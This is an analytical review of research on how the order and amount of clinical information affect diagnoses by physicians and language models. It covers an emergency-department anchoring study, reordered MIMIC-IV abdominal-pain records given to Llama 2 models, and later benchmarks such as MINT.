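*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) looked for effects of early information in real care, using 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had known heart failure and came in short of breath, which can be caused by heart failure but also by a pulmonary embolism. Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse entered a reason for the visit. In 4.1% of cases, that reason mentioned heart failure as well as shortness of breath.

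The figures below are adjusted for differences in the patients' recorded characteristics, and they compare visits to the same physician.

| Outcome | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for pulmonary embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Blood test commonly used to assess heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
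| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When the triage note mentioned heart failure, physicians tested for an embolism about a third less often. Less testing would be reasonable if these patients were less likely to have one, but the rates of diagnosis within 30 days suggest that their risk was about the same. The confidence interval for the difference in those rates runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher. The true risk could therefore have been about a fifth lower, which would justify some of the reduction in testing but probably not all of it. Diagnoses within 30 days are also an imperfect measure of risk, since an embolism that nobody tests for may never be recorded. The difference in emergency-department diagnoses is based on very few patients, since the unadjusted rate in the group whose notes mentioned heart failure was 0.05%, or about two people.

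This is good evidence that early information, or something closely tied to it, influences what physicians do. The study isn't a reordering experiment, because the two groups of notes had different content. A reordering experiment would give every physician the words "heart failure", placed at random near the start or the end of the record. The nurses' mentions of heart failure also weren't random. Patients whose notes mentioned it had been in hospital for it more often and had fewer risk factors for an embolism. The study could adjust for these differences, but not for signs missing from the data, such as swollen legs. Ly and colleagues also point out that a patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" would probably tell the physician the same thing, so the physician may be responding to the patient rather than the note.

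Still, every patient had a diagnosis of heart failure on record, so the triage note mostly repeated what the physician could have found in the record. It probably made physicians think of heart failure sooner, which is similar to the effect of changing the order of the information.

### Why early information sometimes wins and sometimes loses

Distortion favours whichever diagnosis is ahead, but the family physicians judging a urinary tract infection gave more weight to what they read last. One possible explanation is that a second bias, which makes later findings seem stronger by contrast with earlier ones, can outweigh the distortion. Suppose the opening findings make diabetes four times as likely as depression. Four neutral findings follow, and the physician reads each as slightly favouring diabetes, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which raises the odds to 5.9. The last findings favour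 depression by a factor of four. If the physician reads those correctly, the odds fall to about 1.5 and diabetes stays ahead, which is a primacy effect. If the distortion is the same but contrast makes the last findings seem twice as strong, the odds fall to 0.7 and depression moves ahead, which is a recency effect.

The clarity of the later evidence therefore matters a great deal, because a bias of one or two points can decide how a physician reads a neutral finding but makes little difference to one that strongly favours a diagnosis. Earlier research outside medicine, reviewed by Kostopoulou and colleagues, found that distortion usually shrinks as evidence becomes clearer. It also found that people who change their minds begin to distort in favour of their new preference, which would give the latest evidence more influence. In the 2014 studies, physicians distorted clear findings about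 as much as neutral ones, but the clear findings still changed many of their minds. The laboratory results in the urinary case were fairly clear, whereas gardening could be read as exertion or as rest. Clarity is probably the best explanation for the different results, although none of these experiments varied clarity alone.

An early hypothesis doesn't always produce primacy. The physicians who read the urinary history first leaned strongly towards infection, but the laboratory results still lowered their estimates. Confidence in the hypothesis may matter more. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, asked 194 family physicians for a diagnosis from a brief description and again after further, somewhat ambiguous findings. Each extra point of initial certainty on a ten-point scale was associated with about 20% lower odds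 of changing the diagnosis. Physicians still changed or added to their first diagnosis 48% of the time.

Asking for a judgment at every step may also encourage recency, although the results from Chapman and colleagues suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. The steering experiments may have given the later findings an advantage because physicians gave one judgment after reading the three opening findings together, but rated the three opposing findings one at a time and revised their belief after each.

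Physicians in a consultation can also miss later evidence because they stop asking for information once they have a hypothesis. In the chest-pain study, physicians who settled on a muscular cause asked for 16 pieces of information on average, and 37% asked for an ECG. The others asked for 20 pieces on average, and 82% asked for an ECG. In the experiments that found a recency effect, the researchers supplied every finding, so physicians could not miss later evidence by ending the consultation early.

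## Hospital records with examination, laboratory and imaging results reordered

Unlike a physician, a language model can diagnose the same patient repeatedly, with the information in a different order each time, without remembering its earlier attempts. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Hager, Jungmann and colleagues gave three models the records of 2,400 real patients with abdominal pain, with the examination, laboratory and imaging results in all six possible orders. This is full-prompt reordering: the models always had the complete record before they answered, so premature commitment to a diagnosis can't explain the results.

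The largest difference was for Llama 2 Chat, a model from Meta, which correctly diagnosed 66% of the patients with pancreatitis when the results were in one order and 48% when they were in another. Most of the other differences were much smaller, and some may mean very little.

### How the researchers built the cases

The cases come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from almost 300,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. Hager and colleagues looked for emergency patients whose first-listed discharge diagnosis was appendicitis (957 patients), cholecystitis (648), pancreatitis (538) or diverticulitis (257). They removed patients with more than one of the four conditions.

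Much of the remaining work was to keep the diagnosis out of the records, as Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert (2024) describe in *MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making*, the documentation for the dataset. They excluded patients whose history already named the disease, because most of these patients had arrived from elsewhere with a diagnosis. They kept only the findings section of each radiology report, since the radiologist's conclusions could reveal the diagnosis. They replaced any remaining mentions of the disease's name with underscores. If a patient had the same blood test several times, they kept the first result because treatment was least likely to have affected it.

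Each patient's record also had to include a history, a physical examination, laboratory results and abdominal imaging. This let the researchers reorder every record, but it excluded patients whose physicians had made the diagnosis without a scan.

The reordering test used MIMIC-CDM-FI, the version of the dataset that gives the model all the diagnostic information upfront, normally the history of present illness followed by the physical examination, laboratory results and then imaging. In the other version, MIMIC-CDM, the model starts with the history and has to request everything else.

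### The models and the scoring

At the time, the database's data-use agreement barred researchers from sending records to outside servers, so Hager and colleagues couldn't test GPT-4 or any other model that ran only on a company's computers. They chose models they could download, all built on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2: Llama 2 Chat; OASST (Open Assistant), further trained on crowd-sourced conversations; and WizardLM, which Microsoft had trained on machine-generated instructions. They left two medical versions of Llama 2 out of the reordering test because those models couldn't follow the instructions for requesting information.

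Stronger models than these three existed at the time. On a set of US medical licensing exam questions, Llama 2 scored 58.4% and GPT-4 scored 90.2%. The three models also share a common base, so their results are weaker evidence about language models in general than results from three unrelated models would be.

The researchers told each model to give a single diagnosis and nothing else, so it wrote out no reasoning first. They did not tell it that there were only four possible diseases. They counted an answer as correct if it named the patient's disease or an accepted equivalent, such as "infected gallbladder" for cholecystitis. If a model gave several diagnoses, they scored only the first.

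This scoring accepts different wordings of a diagnosis but requires the correct disease. "Gallstones" alone did not count as cholecystitis, because gallstones don't always inflame the gallbladder. One of the medical models failed on cholecystitis largely because it kept giving that answer. A change in measured accuracy could therefore mean that a model switched to a different disease, or only that it named gallstones without the inflammation.

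### How far accuracy moved

Hager and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each disease. The table gives the percentage-point difference in accuracy between the best and worst of the six orders. The last row is a rough estimate of how large that difference would be by chance.

| | Appendicitis | Cholecystitis | Diverticulitis | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.8 | 9.3 | 5.4 | 18.0 |
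| OASST | 0.7 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| WizardLM | 0.8 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Six independent samples | about 1.5 | about 5 | about 8 | about 5 |

The models always chose the most probable next token, so the same prompt always gave the same answer. Any change in diagnosis must therefore have come from something about the reordered text.

Chance could produce differences in accuracy between the six orders even if no order is consistently better. Suppose that reordering changes the diagnoses in borderline cases more or less haphazardly, so that one patient gains a correct diagnosis and another loses one. The gains and losses will rarely cancel exactly, so one order will have the highest accuracy and another the lowest, but the "best" order would do no better than the rest on a new set of patients. The range across the six orders is the largest of these chance differences.

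To estimate the size of such accidents, imagine testing a model that is right half the time on six separate samples of 538 patients. The standard error of each accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 538) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

and the highest and lowest of six such results are on average about 2.5 standard errors apart, which is 5.5 points. The last row of the table repeats this calculation for each disease, using the number of patients and the models' approximate accuracy. By that standard, only three of the twelve ranges stand out: Llama 2 Chat on pancreatitis and cholecystitis, and OASST on cholecystitis. All three ranges for diverticulitis, which had the fewest patients, are smaller than the estimate.

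This rough estimate is probably too high because the researchers used the same patients for all six orders. A patient who is easy to diagnose in one order is usually easy in another, which keeps the accuracies closer together. If any two orders gave different results (right in one, wrong in the other) for 10% of the patients with pancreatitis, with gains and losses equally likely, the expected range would be about 2.4 points, and WizardLM's 5.0 would stand out more. The published accuracies don't show how many results changed, so we can't tell which estimate is closer.

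Llama 2 Chat correctly diagnosed pancreatitis in 355 patients with its best order and 258 with its worst. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference of 97. Random gains and losses would typically produce a difference of only about 22, even if the model had been right in only one of the two orders for as many patients as those totals allow.

As with any change in accuracy, those 97 patients are only the minimum number whose diagnosis changed.

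When Hager and colleagues kept the usual order but asked for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis", WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis fell by 10.6 points, about twice its range over all six orders. WizardLM's small order effects may therefore be part of a general instability, in which almost any change to the prompt alters some answers. Llama 2 Chat was also unstable in this way, but its largest change from rewording "final diagnosis" was 8.7 points on pancreatitis, about half of its range over the six orders.

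### Accuracy in each order

The next table gives the accuracy for each order, in percent. E is the physical examination, L is laboratory results and I is imaging. The usual order is E-L-I. The history always came before all three. Bold type marks the best order in each row.

| | E-L-I | E-I-L | L-E-I | L-I-E | I-E-L | I-L-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 Chat** | | | | | | |
| Appendicitis | 95.1 | 95.4 | 94.9 | 95.6 | **95.7** | **95.7** |
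| Cholecystitis | 48.1 | 41.0 | **48.3** | 46.8 | 40.4 | 39.0 |
| Diverticulitis | 44.0 | **47.1** | 42.4 | 41.6 | 46.3 | 45.9 |
| Pancreatitis | 48.0 | 63.0 | 50.4 | 53.2 | **66.0** | 60.4 |
| **OASST** | | | | | | |
| Appendicitis | 96.9 | **97.6** | 97.0 | 97.0 | **97.6** | 97.2 |
| Cholecystitis | 61.4 | 65.6 | 61.6 | 64.5 | 67.3 | **69.3** |
| Diverticulitis | 48.2 | 46.7 | 47.1 | 41.6 | **48.6** | **48.6** |
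| Pancreatitis | 64.5 | 65.4 | 65.1 | **65.8** | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| **WizardLM** | | | | | | |
| Appendicitis | 96.5 | **97.2** | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| Cholecystitis | 37.4 | 36.4 | 38.0 | **41.8** | 37.2 | 40.7 |
| Diverticulitis | 52.9 | 53.7 | 53.7 | **54.1** | 52.5 | 51.4 |
| Pancreatitis | 73.8 | 78.1 | 75.3 | 75.8 | 77.9 | **78.8** |

The figures come from the supplement to the *Nature Medicine* article, which gives two conflicting sets of results for the usual order (E-L-I). For example, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on the same cholecystitis cases is 64.4% in the tables of accuracy by order but 48.1% in a later table of additional measures. The table above uses the second set because only that set matches the ranges and average accuracies in the main article. With 64.4%, the range for cholecystitis would be 25.3 points instead of 9.3.

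The conflicting figures may come from a different experiment and have been put in the wrong column. In another test, the researchers removed all normal laboratory results, which also improved accuracy most on cholecystitis. Because of the error, the supplement marks the usual order as Llama 2 Chat's best for both cholecystitis and diverticulitis. With the consistent figures, the usual order isn't the best for any disease in any of the three models.

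Hager and colleagues concluded that the best order depends on the disease, so a clinician would have to guess the diagnosis before deciding how to arrange the record. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because some order would come out best for each disease even if the differences were due to chance. For cholecystitis, Llama 2 Chat diagnosed only one more patient correctly with its best order than with the usual one, and several other rows of the results table have ties. It would be fairer to choose the best order using half of the patients and check whether it was still better for the other half.

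A better order would not have made these models good diagnosticians. Averaged over the four diseases, the best single order improved on the usual one by 3.3 points for Llama 2 Chat and by about two points for each of the other models. On a subset of 80 patients, four hospital physicians outscored the models by 16 to 25 points. The physicians read the records only in the usual order, so the study doesn't show whether reordering would have affected them more or less than the models.

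### Primacy or recency?

None of the models showed the same pattern for every disease. Llama 2 Chat showed the clearest recency effect, a tendency to give more weight to information that comes last. In pancreatitis, the decisive evidence is often a blood test, because an inflamed pancreas releases the enzymes lipase and amylase. The model's accuracy for pancreatitis averaged 64.5% with the laboratory results last, 54.2% with them in the middle and 51.8% with them first.

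For the other three diseases, Hager and colleagues found that imaging was the most useful type of result. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on cholecystitis again fits recency, averaging 48.2% with imaging last and 39.7% with imaging first. OASST's accuracy looks like primacy instead, averaging 61.5% with imaging last and 68.3% with imaging first. Llama 2 Chat also did slightly better on diverticulitis with imaging first, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

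However, accuracy only indirectly measures the weight a model gives each item. Moving the scan to the end also moves the examination or the laboratory results forward, so the averages can't isolate the effect of one item's position. The most direct comparison keeps the examination first and swaps the laboratory results with the imaging. When the laboratory results came last, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy was 15 points higher on pancreatitis and 7 points lower on cholecystitis than when imaging came last.

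Both changes may have occurred because the order made Llama 2 Chat more or less likely to answer "pancreatitis", whichever disease the patient had. Across the six orders, the model generally did worse on cholecystitis when it did better on pancreatitis. Accuracy on a single disease can't reveal such a bias, because a model that diagnosed everyone with pancreatitis would score 100% on the patients who have it.

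In the usual order, 43% of the patients whom Llama 2 Chat diagnosed with pancreatitis had one of the other diseases, which gives this explanation some support. To confirm it, the researchers would need to count these mistaken diagnoses in the other five orders too. If the explanation is right, an 18-point gain on pancreatitis doesn't mean that the model became much better at telling the diseases apart.

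### Did the models read the same text each time?

The models could handle only 4,096 tokens at once, including their answer. The average case had 2,080 tokens of relevant information, but the longest had 15,023. If the researchers had cut off whatever didn't fit, reordering would have changed the content as well as the sequence, because the end of the imaging results would have been missing in one order and the end of the laboratory results in another.

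Their procedure avoided this. When a record was too long, they had the model summarise each radiology report separately. If the record still didn't fit, the model summarised all the imaging together, and in rare cases the researchers then removed words from that summary. They did not shorten the history, examination or laboratory results. Reordering a record hardly changes its length, and a model can summarise one report without the rest of the record, so the shortened text should have been about the same in all six orders. Text limits are therefore unlikely to explain the results, although the models received some of the imaging results only in summary.

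A more important limitation is that the history stayed in the same position in every ordering. In these records, the history of present illness often mentions past illnesses, so the experiment can't show whether the models would give past illnesses more weight when they appear at the end of a case, as the family physicians did.

Swapping the examination with the laboratory results is the closest match to the physicians' urinary tract infection case. When imaging came last, this swap changed accuracy by no more than 2.4 points for any model or disease. The models gave diagnoses without probabilities, so this result doesn't show that they were less sensitive to order than the physicians.

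### Later models

The three models are now several generations old. Researchers still use the 2,400 cases, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the six-order test with models from 2025 or 2026.

In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues tested Decision2Care, a system that requests results as it needs them, on 546 emergency admissions of other patients from the same database, covering 12 diseases. At each step, its underlying model assigns a probability to every option on a list instead of writing an answer. Its average accuracy was 86.5%. The researchers then reordered the options, reworded the questions or changed the format of the record in 14 variants. Accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +1.3 percentage points, and only one variant differed significantly from the original after correction for multiple comparisons.

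However, reordering the options differs from reordering the patient's findings, and an average over 12 diseases can hide changes that cancel out. Llama 2 Chat's average accuracy over four diseases varied by only 3.3 points across the six orders, although its accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18 points.

Bao and colleagues also ran newer general-purpose models on the same admissions, using a different system that requests results. With GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, that system correctly diagnosed 94% to 99% of the patients with pancreatitis and 81% to 91% of those with cholecystitis. Llama 2 Chat scored 48% on both with the usual order, although on different patients and with all the results supplied. A model that reliably recognises the decisive finding probably has fewer borderline cases in which the order could change its diagnosis. The older models' results on appendicitis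 are weak evidence of this, since the radiology reports described an enlarged or fluid-filled appendix in 83% of those patients and reordering changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. But high accuracy in one order doesn't guarantee high accuracy in another, so the newer models still need to be tested with the results reordered.

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) gives some reason for caution about small models. It describes a test on the records of children with suspected appendicitis, in which researchers shuffled the sentences of each record without changing the facts. On the shuffled records, MedGemma-4b-it, a small medical model from Google, detected only 12.8% of the appendicitis cases. A hybrid system, in which a language model extracts the findings and a separate statistical model makes the diagnosis, detected 92.6%. MedGemma's low figure doesn't establish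 an order effect, because a weak model may miss many cases in any order. The hybrid design is still a sensible precaution, because if the language model extracts the same findings from both versions of a record, the statistical model receives identical input and must give the same diagnosis.

Other recent papers use the 2,400 cases to study different questions. *MedGuideX* (2026), which is about training models on clinical guidelines, gives an example from MIMIC-CDM-FI with the history, examination, laboratory results and imaging in the usual order. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026), which is about a system that requests its own evidence, kept multiple results of the same type in their original order.

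*BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of tests using clinical text, has the model choose among the four diseases. Using this format to repeat the reordering experiment would rule out "gallstones" as an answer, so every changed diagnosis would be a switch from one disease to another. A researcher would have to restore the laboratory results, which *BRIDGE* leaves out. Running all 2,400 cases in six orders would take 14,400 prompts per model, and the individual answers would let the researcher count the patients whose diagnosis changed and see which diseases the model confused.

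## Hospital records with more test results added

Hager and colleagues also gave each of the three models the patient's history with only one type of result (examination, laboratory or imaging) and compared its accuracy with that on the full record. The models were often more accurate with only one type of result. With only the history and laboratory results, accuracy on pancreatitis rose by 21.6 percentage points for Llama 2 Chat, 9.5 for OASST and 8.6 for WizardLM. With only the history and imaging, accuracy on cholecystitis rose by 18.5 points for Llama 2 Chat and 16.5 for WizardLM.

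The last column of this table adds those gains to the accuracies for the full record in its usual order. All figures are percentages.

| | Full record, usual order | Full record, best of six orders | History and one type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pancreatitis (laboratory results only)** | | | |
| Llama 2 Chat | 48.0 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| OASST | 64.5 | 65.8 | 74.0 |
| WizardLM | 73.8 | 78.8 | 82.4 |
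| **Cholecystitis (imaging only)** | | | |
| Llama 2 Chat | 48.1 | 48.3 | 66.6 |
| WizardLM | 37.4 | 41.8 | 53.9 |

For Llama 2 Chat on pancreatitis, the best order raised accuracy almost as much as removing the examination and the imaging did. On cholecystitis, the best order raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, while removing results raised it by 18.5 points, or about 120 more patients diagnosed correctly. The extra results lowered the model's accuracy on cholecystitis wherever they appeared in the record, so the effect of adding information is at least partly separate from the effect of its order.

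### When losing a correct diagnosis is not a mistake

The order of the information in a record should not affect the diagnosis, but a new finding can justify changing it. For some patients, that change will replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

In an invented example, 100 patients have similar laboratory results. Sixty have pancreatitis and 40 have cholecystitis. Without a scan, the best diagnosis for every patient is pancreatitis, which is right for 60 of them. A scan then shows a thickened gallbladder wall in 80% of the patients with cholecystitis and 20% of those with pancreatitis. The best diagnosis for the 44 patients with a thickened wall is now cholecystitis, which is right for 32 of them. The best diagnosis for the other 56 is still pancreatitis, which is right for 48. The scan raises the number of correct diagnoses from 60 to 80, even though 12 patients with pancreatitis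 who were diagnosed correctly without it are now misdiagnosed.

An ideal reasoner can't do worse on average with more information, because it could always ignore the addition. So if average accuracy across all patients falls after relevant evidence is added, that is a sign of error. But accuracy on a single disease can fall without any mistake in the reasoning, as in the example, where accuracy on pancreatitis falls from 100% to 80%.

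Hager and colleagues report gains for one disease at a time, so some of the lost accuracy could be a reasonable trade of this kind. A fairer comparison would give every patient the same reduced record and average over all four diseases. The researchers also calculated a "theoretical best" by using the most helpful type of result for each disease. This raised average accuracy by 13.4 points for Llama 2 Chat, 3.1 for OASST and 6.7 for WizardLM, but the choice of evidence depends on the correct answer.

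### Why nobody can choose the best test in advance

To choose the most useful type of result or the best order, a physician must first guess the diagnosis. She would supply laboratory results if she suspected pancreatitis and imaging if she suspected one of the other three diseases. If she guessed wrong, she would withhold the evidence most likely to correct her. Hager and colleagues add that this selection would push the model towards her suspicion, so its answer would no longer be an independent second opinion.

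A fixed rule, such as always giving the history and imaging, requires no guessing, but it would leave pancreatic enzymes out of every record, including those of patients with pancreatitis.

Matching the type of result to the disease raised average accuracy, but having the models request results themselves lowered it, from 58.8% to 45.5% for Llama 2 Chat, from 67.8% to 54.9% for OASST and from 65.1% to 53.9% for WizardLM. OASST requested pancreatic enzymes for only 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis, and it diagnosed 44.1% of them correctly, compared with 64.5% when it had the full record. Some of the decline may come from the more complicated task, since the models often made formatting errors or asked for tools that didn't exist.

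### Misread values and normal results

The models probably lost accuracy partly because they couldn't reliably interpret laboratory values. Hager and colleagues gave them each result with its normal range and asked whether the result was low, normal or high. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Llama 2 Chat correctly classified 26.5% of the low results and 50.1% of the high ones, while WizardLM classified 45.8% and 24.1% correctly. OASST did better, at 70.2% and 77.2%, and it also had the least to gain from a reduced record. This pattern fits the explanation, but three models are too few to establish it.

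Misreading can't be the whole cause, because all three models did best on pancreatitis when laboratory results were the only results they had. Findings that suggest a different diagnosis may also contribute. For example, gallstones are a common cause of pancreatitis, so a scan that shows them could lead a model to diagnose gallbladder disease instead.

Removing every normal laboratory result from the full record generally improved accuracy. A hospital could do this without knowing the diagnosis, since software only has to compare each value with its reference range. The filter shortens the record, but it also means the model no longer has to judge whether each value is normal, which it often got wrong. Researchers could separate these two effects by keeping every value in the record and labelling it as low, normal or high.

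Filtering also discards evidence. A normal lipase counts against pancreatitis, and once the filter has removed it, the model can't tell whether the result was normal or nobody ordered the test.

The limit on how much text the models could read probably had little effect on their accuracy. When Hager and colleagues switched off the summaries that made long records fit, average accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.3 points, though it fell by 2.7 to 4.7 points for diverticulitis.

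### Newer models with complete information

Newer models make much better use of hospital records. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 10,000 admissions to the same hospital, covering 19 diseases. The model has to request each finding by name, such as an abdominal examination or a troponin test. The larger models diagnosed 82% to 88% of the patients correctly, and most models did worse on this test than on the one that supplies the full record for the four abdominal diseases.

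The models' earlier weakness may have come partly from unfamiliarity with the task. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) briefly trained models on the benchmark before scoring them. They first trained each model on one case with its correct answer, then rewarded it for giving the answer that most of its own attempts gave. Accuracy rose from a low level to close to that of the physicians. The training may partly have taught the models what kind of answer the scoring accepts, such as "cholecystitis" instead of "gallstones".

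To show that extra test results no longer lower newer models' accuracy, researchers would have to test the same models on both full and partial records. High accuracy on full records alone is not enough. The closest evidence comes from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), in which 32 models requested information one item at a time. Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69). This differs from the 2024 pattern, but it is a comparison between different models, and a stronger model may both request more information and reason better about it.

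In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case began with the symptoms and a question about the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases worth considering. The model then received examination findings and test results, and later gave a final diagnosis. The models often failed more than 80% of the differential questions. Yet all of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where many of the researchers work.

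The scoring exaggerates this contrast. A model passed a question only if it named every correct option and no incorrect ones. If a model had an independent 80% chance of judging each of eight options correctly, it would pass only 17% of such questions (0.8⁸). In the researchers' regression on accuracy per question, final diagnoses scored only about 21 points higher than differentials.

The first question also asks for every diagnosis that fits incomplete evidence, while the second asks for the one disease that fits complete evidence, so the improvement doesn't show what the added results contributed. The press release says that most models improved when they had laboratory results and imaging as well as text. The paper compares questions with images to different questions without them, and accuracy was significantly higher on the image questions for seven of 18 models.

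Rao and colleagues interpret the poor differentials as premature commitment to single answers. If so, the early answers did little lasting harm, because the models usually reached the right diagnosis once they had the remaining evidence. However, the researchers supplied that evidence regardless of what the model had answered. A model that stopped after its first answer, or ordered tests only for the disease it had already named, might never have received it. The cases are also public, so some models' training data may have included them.

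### Histories written after the diagnosis

The histories in the 2,400 cases come from discharge summaries, which physicians write when the patient leaves hospital, by which time the diagnosis is usually known. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much easier this kind of text makes the task. They gave four small open models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV and asked the models to choose among 50 disease groups.

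The models were right 25.2% of the time when given only the patient's sex and chief complaint. Adding triage vital signs and earlier medical history raised accuracy by 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 2.8). Accuracy was 45.3% with the history from the discharge summary, and 39.7% with a shorter summary of the kind other benchmarks use, which a language model had written from the discharge record.

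Deleting disease names from all the texts left these gaps unchanged, so the precaution Hager and colleagues took, removing cases and words that named the disease, doesn't solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues give an invented example of a woman with "weakness" in her triage record and two days of black, tarry stools in the later summary. The stools strongly suggest intestinal bleeding, even though the term never appears in the summary.

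A physician at the bedside might well have asked about the stools, so not all of the gap is hindsight. MIMIC-IV has no notes that emergency physicians wrote during the visit, so it is impossible to separate what the patient reported on arrival from what the writer of the discharge history selected later because it fitted the diagnosis. The gap of about 20 points between the discharge history and the triage information is therefore an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The gap may be larger for the diseases in the 2,400 cases. A simple text classifier gained 45 points on pancreatic disease and 42 on biliary disease, the group that includes cholecystitis, when it read the discharge history instead of the chief complaint.

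In a second experiment, the models could request up to eight sets of real results, including laboratory panels, an imaging report and the admission examination. Both experiments used the same four models, and their average accuracies suggest that how much test results help depends on the history that comes with them.

| Description of the patient | No test results | With requested results |
|---|---|---|
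| Triage record and earlier medical history | 25.4 | 30.8 |
| Summary written from the discharge record | 39.7 | 38.3 |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3 | 43.6 |

Test results helped when the description contained only what the hospital had recorded by triage or already knew about the patient, but not when it came from the discharge record. The small declines there could be due to chance or to the different instructions in the second experiment. But the instructions for requesting results were the same for all three descriptions, so they don't easily explain why the results helped only in the first case.

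This matters for the information-quantity test because every version of the record included the discharge history. A model that already has a history pointing to cholecystitis gains less from further results, which can still mislead it. The same results might have helped more with a history taken on arrival. The test shows that the three models handled extra evidence badly in these records, but not how much evidence a model should receive in an emergency department.

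Accuracy on discharge records is best read as a measure of how well a model reviews a case that physicians have already investigated. It probably overstates how well the model would diagnose a new patient. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because the ranking of six models barely changed between the discharge summaries and the triage information.

Discharge summaries may also make the task easier because, as Schwethelm and colleagues point out, they can omit distracting observations and diagnoses that the physicians considered and rejected. Llama 2 Chat lost accuracy even though much of this distraction may already have been removed from the records it was given. Notes written during the visit would contain more of it.

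## Laboratory results shown early or late in a multi-turn case

The models that read the 2,400 hospital records always saw the laboratory results before they answered. When findings arrive in steps, researchers can distinguish an order effect from premature commitment to a diagnosis only if they control both when each finding appears and when the model answers.

In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang and colleagues tested 11 models on MINT, a set of 1,035 multiple-choice cases that a model reads in pieces over several turns. They report that saving the laboratory results for later prevents an accuracy drop of up to 23.3%, but their own figures suggest that the timing of the model's answer caused the drop, rather than the position of the laboratory results.

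### Cutting exam cases into pieces

Most of the cases are exam questions. MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, supplied 600 cases, and the rest came from two other question sets and two sets of dermatology cases. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, divided each case into pieces, gave each piece one of 13 labels, such as chief complaint, physical examination or laboratory results, and reworded it as a complete sentence. The average case takes about nine turns.

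Cutting and rewording a case could lose information, so the researchers joined the pieces back together and gave them to the models in a single prompt. Accuracy was on average only 0.76 points lower than with the original text, but some individual changes were larger. Med42-v2-8B, a small medical model, got six fewer of the 62 MedBullets cases right. The check covered only the original order, and a sentence that reads naturally after the physical examination may be harder to interpret at the start of a case.

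### Asking the question first or last

In the question-first setting, the model sees the diagnostic question and answer options before any information about the patient. It then receives the case one piece at a time. At each turn it can wait, answer or change its answer, and it is instructed to wait if the information is insufficient. In the question-last setting, the model reads the same pieces in the same order but sees the question only at the end, so it can't commit to an answer prematurely.

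Here are the accuracies, in percent, of two models on the MedQA cases. The first is a small commercial model from OpenAI, and the second is a larger model related to Med42-v2-8B.

| | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: last answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 |

GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 19 points lower when it answered early, and it recovered nearly all of that loss after reading the rest of the case. It changed a wrong answer to the right one in 20.0% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%. Fang and colleagues call this self-correction, but any competent reader would show the same imbalance, because new evidence usually favours the correct diagnosis.

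Med42-v2-70B answered 99.9% of the MINT cases after seeing only the question and the options, so its 38.5% accuracy reflects guesses made without the case information. These early answers also explain the largest improvement in the paper, a gain of 62.6 points when the question came last. That figure matches the model's results on one set of dermatology cases, where it got 29.3% right by guessing and 91.9% right after reading the case.

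Med42-v2-70B's final answers, given after it had read the whole case, were right 68.3% of the time, compared with 79.0% when the question came last. The clinical findings and their order were the same in both conditions, so order doesn't explain this 11-point loss. Anchoring on the early guess seems more likely. A wrong guess could have persisted because it was now part of the text the model was reading, or because the instructions told a model that chose to wait after answering to repeat its previous answer.

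Some models also waited so long that they never answered. On MedQA in the question-first setting, the last answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 93.2% of the cases it answered, but it left 21.7% of cases unanswered, so it was right in about 73% of all cases. Google's MedGemma-27B left half of the cases unanswered. Fang and colleagues found that models that waited longer lost less accuracy at their first answer, but part of that advantage may come from not answering the harder cases.

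### Moving the laboratory results

For the reordering test, Fang and colleagues used the 249 MedQA cases that included laboratory results. They spread each case over ten turns and put the results at turn 2, 5 or 10.

GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on receiving the laboratory results in 75.0% of cases when they came at turn 2, but in only 13.9% when they came at turn 5 and 8.3% when they came at turn 10. With the results at turn 2, the model answered immediately in 88.0% of cases involving diseases that physicians diagnose mainly from laboratory results, such as hormonal disorders and infections, and in 45.5% of cases involving other diseases, such as skin diseases.

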